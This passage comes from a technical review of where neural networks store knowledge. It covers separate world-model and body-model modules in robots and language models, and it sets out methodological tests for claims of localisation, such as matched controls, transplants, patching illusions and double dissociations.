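Designers can also make the world model a separate network. Niimi (2026), in *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, did this for smartphone reviews. The world model is small and trained on customer profiles, which list features such as the phone's brand, price range and rating. It gives each profile an energy, which is lower for more plausible combinations of features. Moving a mid-priced Apple phone into the cheapest range raised the energy by 7.4%, while the same change for a minor brand lowered it by 1%. A third network, the adapter, turns the world model's activations into vectors that go before the GPT-2 prompt. GPT-2, whose weights stay fixed, then writes the review.

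This world model is fully runnable, since it can judge a profile without GPT-2. It also helps with the writing. The prediction error on real reviews was 3.32 with the world model, 3.52 when the adapter read the profile directly, and 3.59 for GPT-2 with only a written prompt. But the knowledge is less cleanly separated than the diagram of the system suggests. GPT-2 had already been trained on many web pages, and the adapter was trained on the reviews themselves, so both may also hold knowledge about phones.

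In a robot, the equivalent step is to separate predictions about the world from decisions about what to do. *JEPA Dots* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller with two branches. One predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a given action, as activations rather than pictures. The other chooses actions to carry out a written instruction. The first branch has no access to the instruction, because what happens when a robot arm moves left doesn't depend on why it moved. When the researchers changed only the instruction, the predictions didn't change at all. The design guarantees this, so the test mainly confirms that they built the controller correctly.

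Both branches receive their images through the same visual network, which learns from both tasks. The design therefore separates the information each branch receives, but not all the weights that hold its knowledge. Pan and colleagues note that retraining the controller without affecting the predictions would require freezing the visual network too. The finished robot doesn't use the prediction branch, which only serves to improve training. Deleting that branch would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, but much of what the branch had contributed would presumably remain in the visual network.

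### What a built-in part can tell an interpreter

Unlike with ordinary models, researchers already know where certain knowledge sits in these models. A good method for locating knowledge should therefore identify the virology module in a GRAM model when researchers don't supply its location. A method that fails this test would be hard to trust on a model where the location is unknown.

The experiments also show that the location of knowledge may make little difference to the network. Designers chose the reserved neurons arbitrarily, in one case with a random number generator, and training put the knowledge there. This supports Hase and colleagues' suggestion that many places in a network could store a given fact. Where a fact is found in an ordinary model may therefore depend more on chance during training than on how the model works.

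A module called "virology" holds whatever reduced the error on texts with that label. In GRAM, those texts were papers from a biomedical archive, while the scientific papers in the general data came from arXiv, which has much less biomedicine, so the module probably also learned a good deal of general biomedical vocabulary. The core, in turn, learned some virology. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the dimension reserved for California also picked up Oregon and Texas. Interpreters therefore need experiments to establish what a part contains, because its label shows only what the designers wanted to put there.

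Knowing where knowledge is stored also doesn't explain how it is represented. Roland and colleagues place no constraints on what happens inside a module, so its neurons can store features in superposition just as an ordinary layer's can. Researchers have a smaller part to study, but they face the same difficulty inside it. The module also can't run alone, because it depends on the core's attention heads and the core's other computations. DEMix has no shared core, so each module has to learn basic language from its own small share of the data, and the results were very poor.

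The biggest gap is between these models and ordinary ones, which have no reserved weights and no limit on their connections. Gao and colleagues have made a first attempt to bridge it by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They also train the sparse model so that a mixture of its layers and the ordinary model's layers still gives the ordinary model's predictions. The early results are promising, but the sparse model could learn to imitate the ordinary model's activations and outputs while computing them differently. A circuit found in the sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about the ordinary one, and researchers would still have to test it there.

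## Can a system's model of its own body be isolated?

A body model is an internal state that represents a system's own physical form, such as its limbs, joints and responses to commands. A robot's body suits this kind of search because it stays the same while the robot's tasks change. The legs are the same whether the robot is walking or turning on the spot, so a controller could in principle store knowledge of the legs separately from knowledge of how to walk.

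A robot's form, such as the length of its leg, is the same in every situation, so a controller could hold it in the weights, as a language model holds a fact. The robot's pose changes all the time, and most robots measure it with sensors in their joints and feed these measurements, called proprioception, to the controller. Finding the pose in a controller's activations is therefore weak evidence of a body model. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the pose wouldn't count as learned, because it is already in the input.

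### Body models built as separate parts

Engineers know where a robot's body model is if they build it themselves. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a robot that kept updating an explicit model of its own shape, which helped it recover from damage. Later systems learned to predict what a robot's sensors would register after a given action. In 2022, Lipson and others trained a visual self-model, which predicts the space a robot's body fills in any pose. Its uses include planning movements and detecting damage.

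A more recent visual self-model can learn while other bodies are in view. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They gave the system no description of the robot's shape and didn't label which body in the camera image was the robot's, so it had to identify the robot first.

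One network compares the robot's joint angles with the outline of each body in the picture. Suppose the robot's left arm is up in one picture and down in another taken a minute later. The joint angles from the first moment should match one of the outlines in the first picture, and probably none in the second. The researchers trained the network to give a higher score to the picture from the same moment, and it learned to find the matching body without any labels. It chose the right outline in 99.7% of test pictures that also showed a human, and in 99.5% of simulated pictures that showed a second, identical robot, so appearance gave no clue.

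The body model is a second network, trained on the outlines that the first one picks. It takes the joint angles and a point in space, and estimates whether the robot's body fills that point. The overlap between the predicted and real bodies was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, which matched a version trained on perfectly labelled outlines. When the researchers swapped some of the outlines so that only 70% were right, the overlap fell to 0.72.

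Researchers can run this body model without running a controller to find where the left hand would be at any joint angles. To make the robot touch a lamp, they adjusted the joint angles until the model placed the hand at the lamp. The real hand got close enough to switch the lamp on in 44 of 50 trials. In a harder test, the robot had to reach the lamp through a round hole in a board, and it succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts. But the model covers only geometry, not forces or balance, so the robot needed external support when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

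### Looking for a body model that nobody designed

In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) asked whether a body model can form on its own inside an ordinary controller. They reasoned that if a robot keeps learning new behaviours with the same body, the part of the network that represents the body should change the least. They call this part the "self", meaning a stable group of neurons, not consciousness.

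Their main robot is simulated and has four legs with two motorised joints each. Its controller is a small feed-forward network (an MLP) with 48 inputs, two hidden layers of 150 neurons each and eight outputs, which gives it about 31,000 weights. The network learned by trial and error to walk, to "wiggle" (turn on the spot) and to "bob" (hop up and down). The researchers trained it on one behaviour until its score levelled off, then moved to the next, carrying over only the weights. They went through this cycle 50 times, in ten runs with different random starts. As a control, they trained eight networks on walking alone for the same number of phases.

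To compare the networks before and after a switch of behaviour, they gave both the same sensor readings, drawn from all three behaviours. Otherwise a neuron might seem to have changed only because the robot was in different situations. They then measured how similarly each pair of neurons in a layer responded:

R_ij = cos(a_i, a_j)

Here a_i lists the rescaled activations of neuron i across all the readings. The value is 1 if two neurons rise and fall together, −1 if one rises whenever the other falls, and 0 if they are unrelated. The co-activation matrix is the table of these values for a whole layer.

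Next, they linked every pair of neurons whose value was at least 0.70 or at most −0.70, and counted each connected set as one group. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 have a value of 0.9, neurons 2 and 3 have −0.8, and neurons 1 and 3 have −0.6, the first two links put all three in one group, although neurons 1 and 3 aren't similar enough to be linked directly. They took the largest group in each layer to be the self and pooled all the other neurons as the "task" part.

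A neuron can also take over another's role during training, so they matched the neurons across the two networks. They chose the one-to-one pairing that made the paired neurons' activations as similar as possible overall. Each matched pair then got a persistence score:

persistence = (activation similarity + connectivity similarity) / 2

The first term compares the neuron's activations before and after the switch. The second does the same for the neuron's row in the co-activation matrix, which records how it relates to the other neurons. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8, which the researchers would describe as a 20% change in the neuron.

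### How stable the largest group is

Over 916 behaviour switches, the task part changed by 16.9 percentage points more than the largest group did. That group levelled off at about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. In networks trained only to walk, the task part and the largest group were almost equally stable in the first layer and differed modestly in the second. Networks trained only to wiggle or only to bob gave similar results. Long training alone therefore doesn't produce the gap.

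Jhunjhunwala and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶ for the gap, but they describe it as a measure of consistency, because the switches within one run aren't independent. Counting the ten runs gives a more realistic sample size, and their results were very similar.

A bigger concern is that the method may favour large groups. Neurons are grouped because they respond alike, so each neuron in a large group has many possible partners that would match it nearly as well, while a neuron with an unusual response has few. A large set of redundant neurons could get a high persistence score for this reason alone. The walking networks don't rule this out because their largest groups stayed small, although the researchers had expected these networks to form one big group. A better-matched control would be a group of the same size with equally similar neurons.

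The researchers also intervened on the largest group and the task part while the network learned its next behaviour, using the same number of neurons in each. In the freezing test, they kept the weights leading into the chosen neurons fixed. If the largest group already contains what the next behaviour needs, freezing it should do less harm than freezing the task part. In the lesion test, they replaced the chosen neurons' weights with random ones on the same scale, which should do more harm when the neurons are in the largest group.

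| Test | Matched pairs of runs | Better outcome when applied to | Median advantage | Resamples agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 594 | The largest group | 1.6% | 92.7% |
| Lesion | 504 | The task part | 0.6% | 91.3% |

Both results are in the predicted direction but small. The last column shows how often the direction stayed the same when the researchers redrew the pairs at random, and both figures fall short of the usual 95%. A second analysis, which ranked the runs within each type of switch, supported both results more strongly. The tests show at most that the largest group matters slightly more for learning a new behaviour than an equal number of other neurons. They don't show that a robot could lose its knowledge of its body and keep its other abilities.

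The gap in persistence also appeared in a simulated six-legged robot with 18 joints, which learned the same three behaviours in six runs, and in a simulated arm that learned sequences of three to five tasks, such as hammering and closing a window. There are no freezing or lesion results for these robots, only evidence that the largest group is more persistent. The grouping thresholds also differed, at 0.55 for the six-legged robot and 0.9 for the arm. On the four-legged robot, the gap was positive over a wide range of thresholds but collapsed at 0.95 and above. The replications suggest that the stability isn't specific to one robot, but they aren't exact repeats because the threshold had to change.

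### Does "stable" mean "body"?

Other things stayed the same along with the body. The sensor readings always arrived in the same format, the floor was always flat and gravity never changed. The goals also overlapped, since the scoring rules for wiggling and bobbing both penalised jerky actions and sideways drift. The stable group might therefore be a shared backbone that turns sensor readings into something useful for any task. It was largest in the first layer, nearest the sensors, where such a backbone would be most likely to form.

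Jhunjhunwala and colleagues argue that neurons which keep working together across walking, wiggling and bobbing can't encode just one of those behaviours, and so are likely to help coordinate a representation of the body's state and dynamics. They add that the group appeared only when the behaviours varied and that it is functionally important for learning the next one. But all of this would also be true of a shared backbone, meaning a group of neurons reused across tasks, whatever they represent. Any network that learns several related tasks in turn has a reason to reuse some of its neurons. The researchers suggest reusing the stable group as a backbone for new behaviours.

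To settle the question, researchers would have to change the robot's body. They could take a trained network, make one of the robot's legs longer or heavier, and train the network further on the same behaviours. If the stable group is a body model, most of the adjustment should happen there and the task part should stay much as it was, the reverse of the pattern seen when the behaviour changes. Researchers would also need to keep the body the same and change something else, such as the slope of the floor. A body model should change much less in this case than when the body changes, while a general backbone might adjust to either change.

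A more direct test would use robots with legs of different lengths, without giving the controller the length as input. If the stable group models the body, a probe should read leg length better from that group than from an equal number of other neurons. Replacing the group's activations with those from a longer-legged robot should also make the robot move as if its legs were longer. The published experiments include neither test, because the researchers deliberately kept the four-legged robot's body and surroundings unchanged. The researchers do suggest testing whether reusing the stable group helps after damage to a joint or a change in friction.

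We also don't know whether a similar group would appear in a transformer. All the controllers in the study were MLPs, and the arm's controller, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, was still tiny by current standards. The method could probably be adapted, since the researchers cite a 2025 study that applied a related graph analysis to transformers. But they found that the stable group was clearest in medium-sized networks. They think a very large network is less likely to reuse a compact set of neurons because it has room to learn each behaviour separately. If so, the effect could be weak in a transformer with billions of parameters.

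### Joint positions in robot transformers

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models. These transformers take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They are usually built from a model already trained on images and text. Most also receive the robot's pose, but their designers disagree about where the pose should enter the network.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, compared five methods of supplying a robot's pose to one such model, π0.5, in a simulated kitchen. The pose was a list of 16 numbers giving the position and orientation of the robot's hand and base and the state of its gripper. The table shows success rates for two of these methods.

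| Where the pose enters | Simple tasks, current pose | Multi-stage tasks, current pose | Multi-stage tasks, last eight poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 54.6% | 28.4% | |
| With the images and text | 56.8% | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| In the part that generates actions | 55.7% | 28.2% | 39.0% |

On simple tasks, the pose made little difference. The best of the five designs, which wrote the numbers into the text prompt, reached only 57.7%. The cameras show much of the arm, so the model can probably see most of what it needs. A short history of poses helped more on multi-stage tasks, where recent movements may show which stage the robot has reached. Filling all eight places with copies of the current pose gave only 30.8% success, so the benefit came from the changes over time, not the extra inputs. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

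Zhao and colleagues also measured how the pose affects the model's actions. They ran the model with and without the pose on the same images and random noise, and compared two differences:

c = action with the pose − action without it

r = expert's action − action without the pose

The cosine similarity of c and r is 1 if the pose shifts the action directly towards what an expert did. When the pose entered the part of the model that generates actions, the similarity was 0.08 with one pose and 0.27 with eight. The model uses the pose, but only part of the effect is towards the expert's action.

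This is causal evidence about an input rather than a body model, since the model could use joint readings this way without representing how long the arm is or how its joints connect. The 16 numbers also include the base's position in the room, which isn't a fact about the body.

A better test is whether a model represents which body it has. *Deleting Body Information from the Action Interface Causes Zero-Shot Transfer* (preprint, July 2026) examines this in a released vision-language-action model. Each robot's training pictures come from different rooms, so a probe that appears to identify the robot might really be identifying the background. The study therefore swapped the robot in the image while keeping the scene the same. Most of the probe's apparent success came from the scene. A modest amount of information about the body remained, and a probe on the raw pixels did worse in all three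 splits of the data.

Yet the study found that the model's actions were "body-light", meaning they depended little on this information. If this holds for other models, knowledge of the body could meet the condition for representational localisation but not for causal localisation.

A controlled experiment in the same preprint suggests that ignoring the body can even be useful. It used ten robot arms, five for training and five for testing. Each controller had two parts, one that determined what the task required and one that moved the joints. When the signal between the parts carried no information about the body, skills transferred to the test arms without further training. Adding enough body information to the signal ruined the transfer on all five test arms. The designers separated knowledge of the task from knowledge of the body by restricting what could pass between the two parts.

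### Language models that lose track of their limbs

Other tests examine behaviour instead of activations. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put nine general-purpose vision-language models in control of a simulated human body. Every half second, the model received a picture from the body's point of view and a written history, then chose a movement such as walking, turning or sitting. A separate program carried out the movement, and the simulator prevented falls, so failures usually came from bad choices rather than poor balance.

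In each of 1,218 episodes, a model had to find an object in a house and go to it, and for beds, couches and toilets it also had to sit down. The best model, Gemini 3.1, found the object, reached it and sat down in 16.8% of the episodes that required all three. Recognising objects wasn't the main problem, since the target came into view in 69.9% of Gemini's episodes and the model acknowledged seeing it in 64.9%.

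Across all nine models, 68% of the episodes in which the model found the target failed at the next stage. In 20% of these failures, the model kept moving after the body had arrived. In 14%, it kept sending walk commands while the body was stuck against an obstacle, and in 30% it stopped too far away and reported that it had arrived. Sitting was just as difficult. Models failed 513 times after reaching the seat, and in 58% of those failures they sat down where there was nothing underneath.

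The models also seemed not to account for their limbs. In one episode, an arm knocked over a chair that had been clearly visible a few frames earlier, and the model showed no sign of detecting the contact. Legs and feet collided with something during 28% to 45% of steps, arms and hands during 20% to 35%, and the head during less than 7%. These differences alone aren't good evidence about body awareness, since most furniture is at leg height.

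More importantly, the models received no joint positions and no signal when the body touched something. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the problem. A person with numb limbs and a narrow field of view would also bump into things, despite knowing what a human body is like. The results show that these models couldn't reliably track a pose from pictures alone, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the models represent the form of a body.

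Chen and colleagues showed vision-language models a picture of two bodies, gave them a robot's joint angles, and asked which body was the robot's own. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5 was right 43% of the time when the other body was human and 62% when it was an identical robot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63% and 59%. So joint angles alone weren't enough for the models to identify the robot's body reliably. But the models had no training on this robot, and the 29 angles are hard to interpret without knowing which way each joint turns.

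Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested language models on several robot bodies. For navigation, the models gave commands to a four-legged robot whose own controller handled the walking. One of the eleven tasks was a course of walls with gaps of different widths, which tests a model's knowledge of the robot's dimensions. A simple compass reading improved the overall score of every model configuration they tried. Replacing the forward camera with a view of the robot from outside raised the score of Claude Mythos Preview by 10.7 points out of 100 but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.6. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of where the robot is. This fits the idea that the models lack information about the robot's position and orientation more than they lack general knowledge of bodies.

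Newer language models control robots much better than older ones. According to a Chinese press report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

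HumanCLAW therefore doesn't show that language models can't act through a body, but the newer models' results don't show that they contain a better body model either. In Artificial Analysis' November test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. Some of what it learned about the robot may therefore have been in those files and not in its activations or weights. To test this, researchers could delete everything about the body from the notes and see how much worse the model performs.

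### Keeping the body model outside the network

Some engineers deliberately keep knowledge of the body outside the network. In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built KnowBody, which gives a vision-language model access to a separate body model. The vision-language model, whose weights never change, selects what to do, and the body model determines which command will have the intended effect.

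Writing with a pen is a simple example. The robot accepts commands for the position of its hand, but the writing happens at the tip of the pen. If r is the position of the tip relative to the hand, R is the hand's rotation and x is the point where the tip should go, the hand should move to

p = x − Rr

Suppose the pen tip is 12 cm directly below the hand when the hand is upright. To touch a point on the paper, the upright hand must be 12 cm above it. If the hand tilts by 30 degrees, it must be 10.4 cm above the point and 6 cm to one side. A model that has learned how writing works but not the value of r will miss the paper or push the pen into the table.

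KnowBody starts with a recording of the robot doing an unrelated task (putting bread in a basket), the manufacturer's description of the robot, and some separate measurements. The recording shows how moving the hand changes the wrist camera's view. The body model returns "unknown" if the vision-language model queries it about something the evidence doesn't cover. It also keeps permanent facts, such as the shape of the fingers, separate from temporary ones, such as how the robot is holding the pen.

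Lou and colleagues tested the system on a real arm with four tasks: moving a toy duck, pushing an apple, writing a digit and pouring water. It succeeded in 12 of 16 trials, compared with 4 of 16 when the same model worked without KnowBody. In their tests, a version of π0.5 trained on a large set of robot recordings moved the duck in 19 of 20 trials but never succeeded at writing or pouring, while KnowBody succeeded in 3 of 4 trials at writing and 2 of 4 at pouring.

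The samples are small, and the experiment compared whole systems. KnowBody also checks the results of actions in a separate step and organises what the model is told, so the body model may not account for all of the improvement. A better test would keep everything else the same and give the system a body model whose measurements are wrong.

RoboColiseum, a simulated contest for robot controllers, provides some evidence of this kind. An October press report, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes tests in which the organisers removed one source of information at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a description of the gripper's shape and how it makes contact, the model had persistent trouble positioning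 the hand.

An external body model is much easier to edit than knowledge in a network's weights. If an engineer corrects the length of a finger in KnowBody, every later calculation uses the new length. The system also searches for older conclusions that depended on the wrong value. Suppose it had learned that an object doesn't move if the fingertip stops 2 cm away, but the finger turns out to be 1 cm longer than recorded. The real gap was 1 cm, so KnowBody recalculates the rule from the original records and doesn't use it again until new evidence confirms it. By contrast, ROME's edits to language models often left related answers unchanged.

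The vision-language model presumably still has some knowledge of robot bodies in its weights, since it succeeded in a quarter of the trials without KnowBody. The experiment doesn't locate that knowledge, and the model could draw on it even while using KnowBody. Researchers could test for this by giving KnowBody a false finger length and checking whether the model follows the false value or corrects for it.

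## What evidence does a claim of localisation need?

The stable neurons in a robot's controller may be a body model or a shared backbone, and the published experiments can't distinguish between the two. Claims about facts and skills in language models often have the same weakness, because a result that fits "the knowledge is here" usually fits other explanations too. Seven tests can rule out the most common of these. A claim that a probe can read a fact from a layer needs only a stated target, a control and new test examples, but a claim that the model stores the fact in that layer needs all seven tests.

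### State the target and the size of the part

Before they start, researchers should say what knowledge they are looking for and how large a part of the model it may occupy. Otherwise they can search until they find something and then call it the target.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the mistake on purpose with a copy of BERT whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

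BERT has nearly 37,000 MLP neurons. If each were tested at the 5% significance level, about 1,800 would pass even if none had anything to do with the target. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each neuron would need a p-value below about one in 740,000.

This correction doesn't account for the size of the part. If researchers can choose any size from ten neurons to a whole layer after seeing the results, they will probably find one that gives a good result. Reporting how the result changes as the part grows is safer.

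### Compare the part with something that should fail

A matched control guards against methods that give a positive result wherever they are applied. In the BERT example, a simple probe also predicted the sentiment of reviews from the random network's activations, because those activations still carry some information about the input words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar false positives from sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal methods.

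One control randomises the weights of one layer to test whether that layer's training matters. Another uses a partly trained copy, which can show whether the result appears before the network is able to do the task. A third shuffles the labels to test how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Many of these controls take little compute, and a few are often enough. If a part beats all of 20 random controls, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

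For an edit, the control location needs an equally well-optimised edit, as Wang and Veitch's random attention heads showed.

### Remove it and transplant it

Removing a part of the network shows whether the network depends on it, whereas a probe may read knowledge that the network doesn't use. But removal can also do general damage, so it helps to try a transplant too, either by replacing the part's activations with those from another input or by copying its weights into another version of the model. Damage to almost any part might stop a model from answering "Rome" when asked for Italy's capital, but it is unlikely to make the model answer "Paris", as a transplant from a prompt about France might.

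Backup components can hide the importance of a part when researchers remove it. For example, when GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John got to the shop, John handed a drink to", attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and backup name movers can do a similar job. Suppose the name movers add 3 points to the score for "Mary". If a researcher removes the name movers and the backups make up 70% of the loss, as in the measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the score falls by only 0.9 points. The name movers then look less than a third as important as they are.

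One remedy is to remove the part and its backups together. Another is to hold all later components at their ordinary activations during the removal so they can't compensate.

### How a transplant can mislead

Researchers often transplant a single direction rather than all of a layer's activations, for example when they use distributed alignment search. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that transplanting a single direction can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

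Suppose a layer has two activations, (a, b). The first, a, is +1 or −1 depending on some feature of the input, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second, b, drives the output but is 0 for every normal input. A patch along a direction v of length 1 gives

patched = base + ((source − base) · v) v

The base run has activations (−1, 0) and the source run has (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1), rescaled to length 1, adds (1, 1) to the base.

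| What the researcher copies | Activations afterwards | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | None |
| The direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | None |
| The direction (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | None |
| The direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Changes |
| Both activations in full | (1, 0) | None |

The diagonal patch uses the variation in a to switch on b. A researcher who tried only this patch might conclude that the layer carries the feature to the output, although neither activation did so before the patch. The last row shows the mistake, because copying the whole layer has no effect.

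Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Whether the model answers "Mary" or "John" depends partly on a signal about which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this signal, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone on average, and a reduction above 100% means it has reversed.

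| What they copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The unread part exists because the MLP layer's output matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on anything later. For the residual stream, the researchers defined the unread part as whatever the name movers don't read. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the unread part, while the residual stream direction worked well without it. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

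This also helps explain why ROME can edit a fact in a layer where tracing finds no sign of it. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening on one direction. The intervention almost completely stopped working when they removed the unread part of that direction. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer in a layer that never held the fact.

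### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had developed. They argue that removing the unread part can make a good direction fail as well. Their example is a network with one input x and three hidden activations, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second activation plus the third, so the third carries the signal. Patching the third activation from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. After they remove the unread part of the third activation's direction, the patch raises the output to only 1.8.

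This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. If it is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale it, and they expect this to strengthen their objection, but in this example it does the opposite. The example still reveals a limit of the test. Because the network has only one output, removing the unread part of any useful direction always leaves the same direction, so even an illusory one passes after rescaling.

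Wu and colleagues' practical objections are stronger. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, and they interpret this as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share the signal, so one that removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name is important. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on facts, which fitted each direction to a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Such a direction may simply produce the other answer in the pair, and wouldn't be expected to work for other landmarks.

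The two groups also disagree about what counts as real structure. A layer could contain two directions that carry the same information and normally cancel out. Wu and colleagues would consider finding such a pair a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that such pairs are possible but doubt that they are common. Their result with random weights supports them, since a layer with random weights can't have learned anything about names.

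The dispute may not matter to a researcher who only wants to control the model. But a claim about how the model normally works needs more evidence than a successful patch along one direction. Copying all of the component's activations is an easy extra check. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position must pass through it.

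### The choice of corruption and metric

Even when researchers patch whole components, their results depend on the experimental setup. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated earlier experiments, varying one choice at a time.

They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise, as causal tracing does, and replacing the subject with a similar one, for example the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers, as Meng and colleagues had found. With replacement, the peak was two to five times lower and hard to see.

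Noise may exaggerate the peak because the model never encountered such noise in training. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the name movers in GPT-2 small normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise added, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names instead, the heads attended just as strongly as before, but to the other name. Noise therefore disrupts how the heads work as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results from noise are wrong, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

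The choice of metric also affects which parts of the model look important. Some heads push the model away from the right answer, so restoring them should lower that answer's probability. But if corruption has already reduced the probability to 0.03, it can't fall by more than 0.03, and a harmful head may look unimportant. The difference between the scores for the right and wrong names has no such limit. In the experiments on facts, the last token of the subject also stood out much less when measured by score difference. With replacement, its total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by score difference.

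Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three, five or ten layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers may work together, or restoring a group may stop corrupted information from leaking in between them. Such a peak is evidence about the whole group, not the middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with replacement, score differences and single layers, though they tested only models with up to 6 billion parameters.

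### Selectivity in both directions

If removing part of a model ruins one ability and leaves another intact, the part may still have no special connection with the first ability. The first task may be harder, so that any damage affects it sooner. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs only the first ability and another impairs only the second.

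In a classic example from memory research, a patient known as H.M. had parts of both temporal lobes surgically removed. Afterwards he could remember a short list of numbers for a few seconds but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only one or two numbers but had normal long-term memory. One task being harder than the other can't explain both cases, because whichever task is harder, one of the patients did well on it and badly on the easier one.

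If a language model stores its knowledge of virology and law separately, deleting part A should damage virology but not law, and deleting part B should do the reverse. Only half of this evidence exists for the separate capacities in TaxiGPT. Deleting its representation of direction leaves its moves legal, but nobody has reported a deletion that makes the moves illegal and leaves that representation intact.

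Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that each part does only one job. Suppose part A supplies 80% of the signal for virology and 20% for law, part B supplies the rest, and the model needs at least half of a subject's signal to answer questions on it. Deleting A leaves 20% of the signal for virology and 80% for law, and deleting B does the reverse. Each deletion seems to affect only one subject, although both parts contribute to both. Measuring small changes in performance, and not only whether answers are right or wrong, would reveal the overlap.

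### Unfamiliar inputs and new predictions

A part of a model that researchers find using one set of prompts may matter only for those prompts. Researchers can check for this by testing the part on new wordings, names and subjects, just as they test a model on new data to check for overfitting. The new inputs should differ in ways that shouldn't matter to the knowledge. For example, a claim about where a model stores the capital of Canada should also hold for a question that begins with "Ottawa".

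However, success on new inputs isn't enough to establish localisation. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wordings. It still had a substantial effect, even though it relied on a pathway that the model didn't normally use.

A harder test of an explanation is whether it predicts a different kind of behaviour from the one researchers used to find it. This guards against explanations that researchers adjust until they fit. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict that long lists would cause errors, and such lists did cause errors. By contrast, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing didn't predict the best layer for editing a fact, though many people would have expected it to. Researchers should state a prediction like this in advance, along with the result that would count against it.

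### Several explanations can pass

More than one explanation can pass all the tests that researchers apply. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

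One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right output for all four combinations of inputs, but they need different intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

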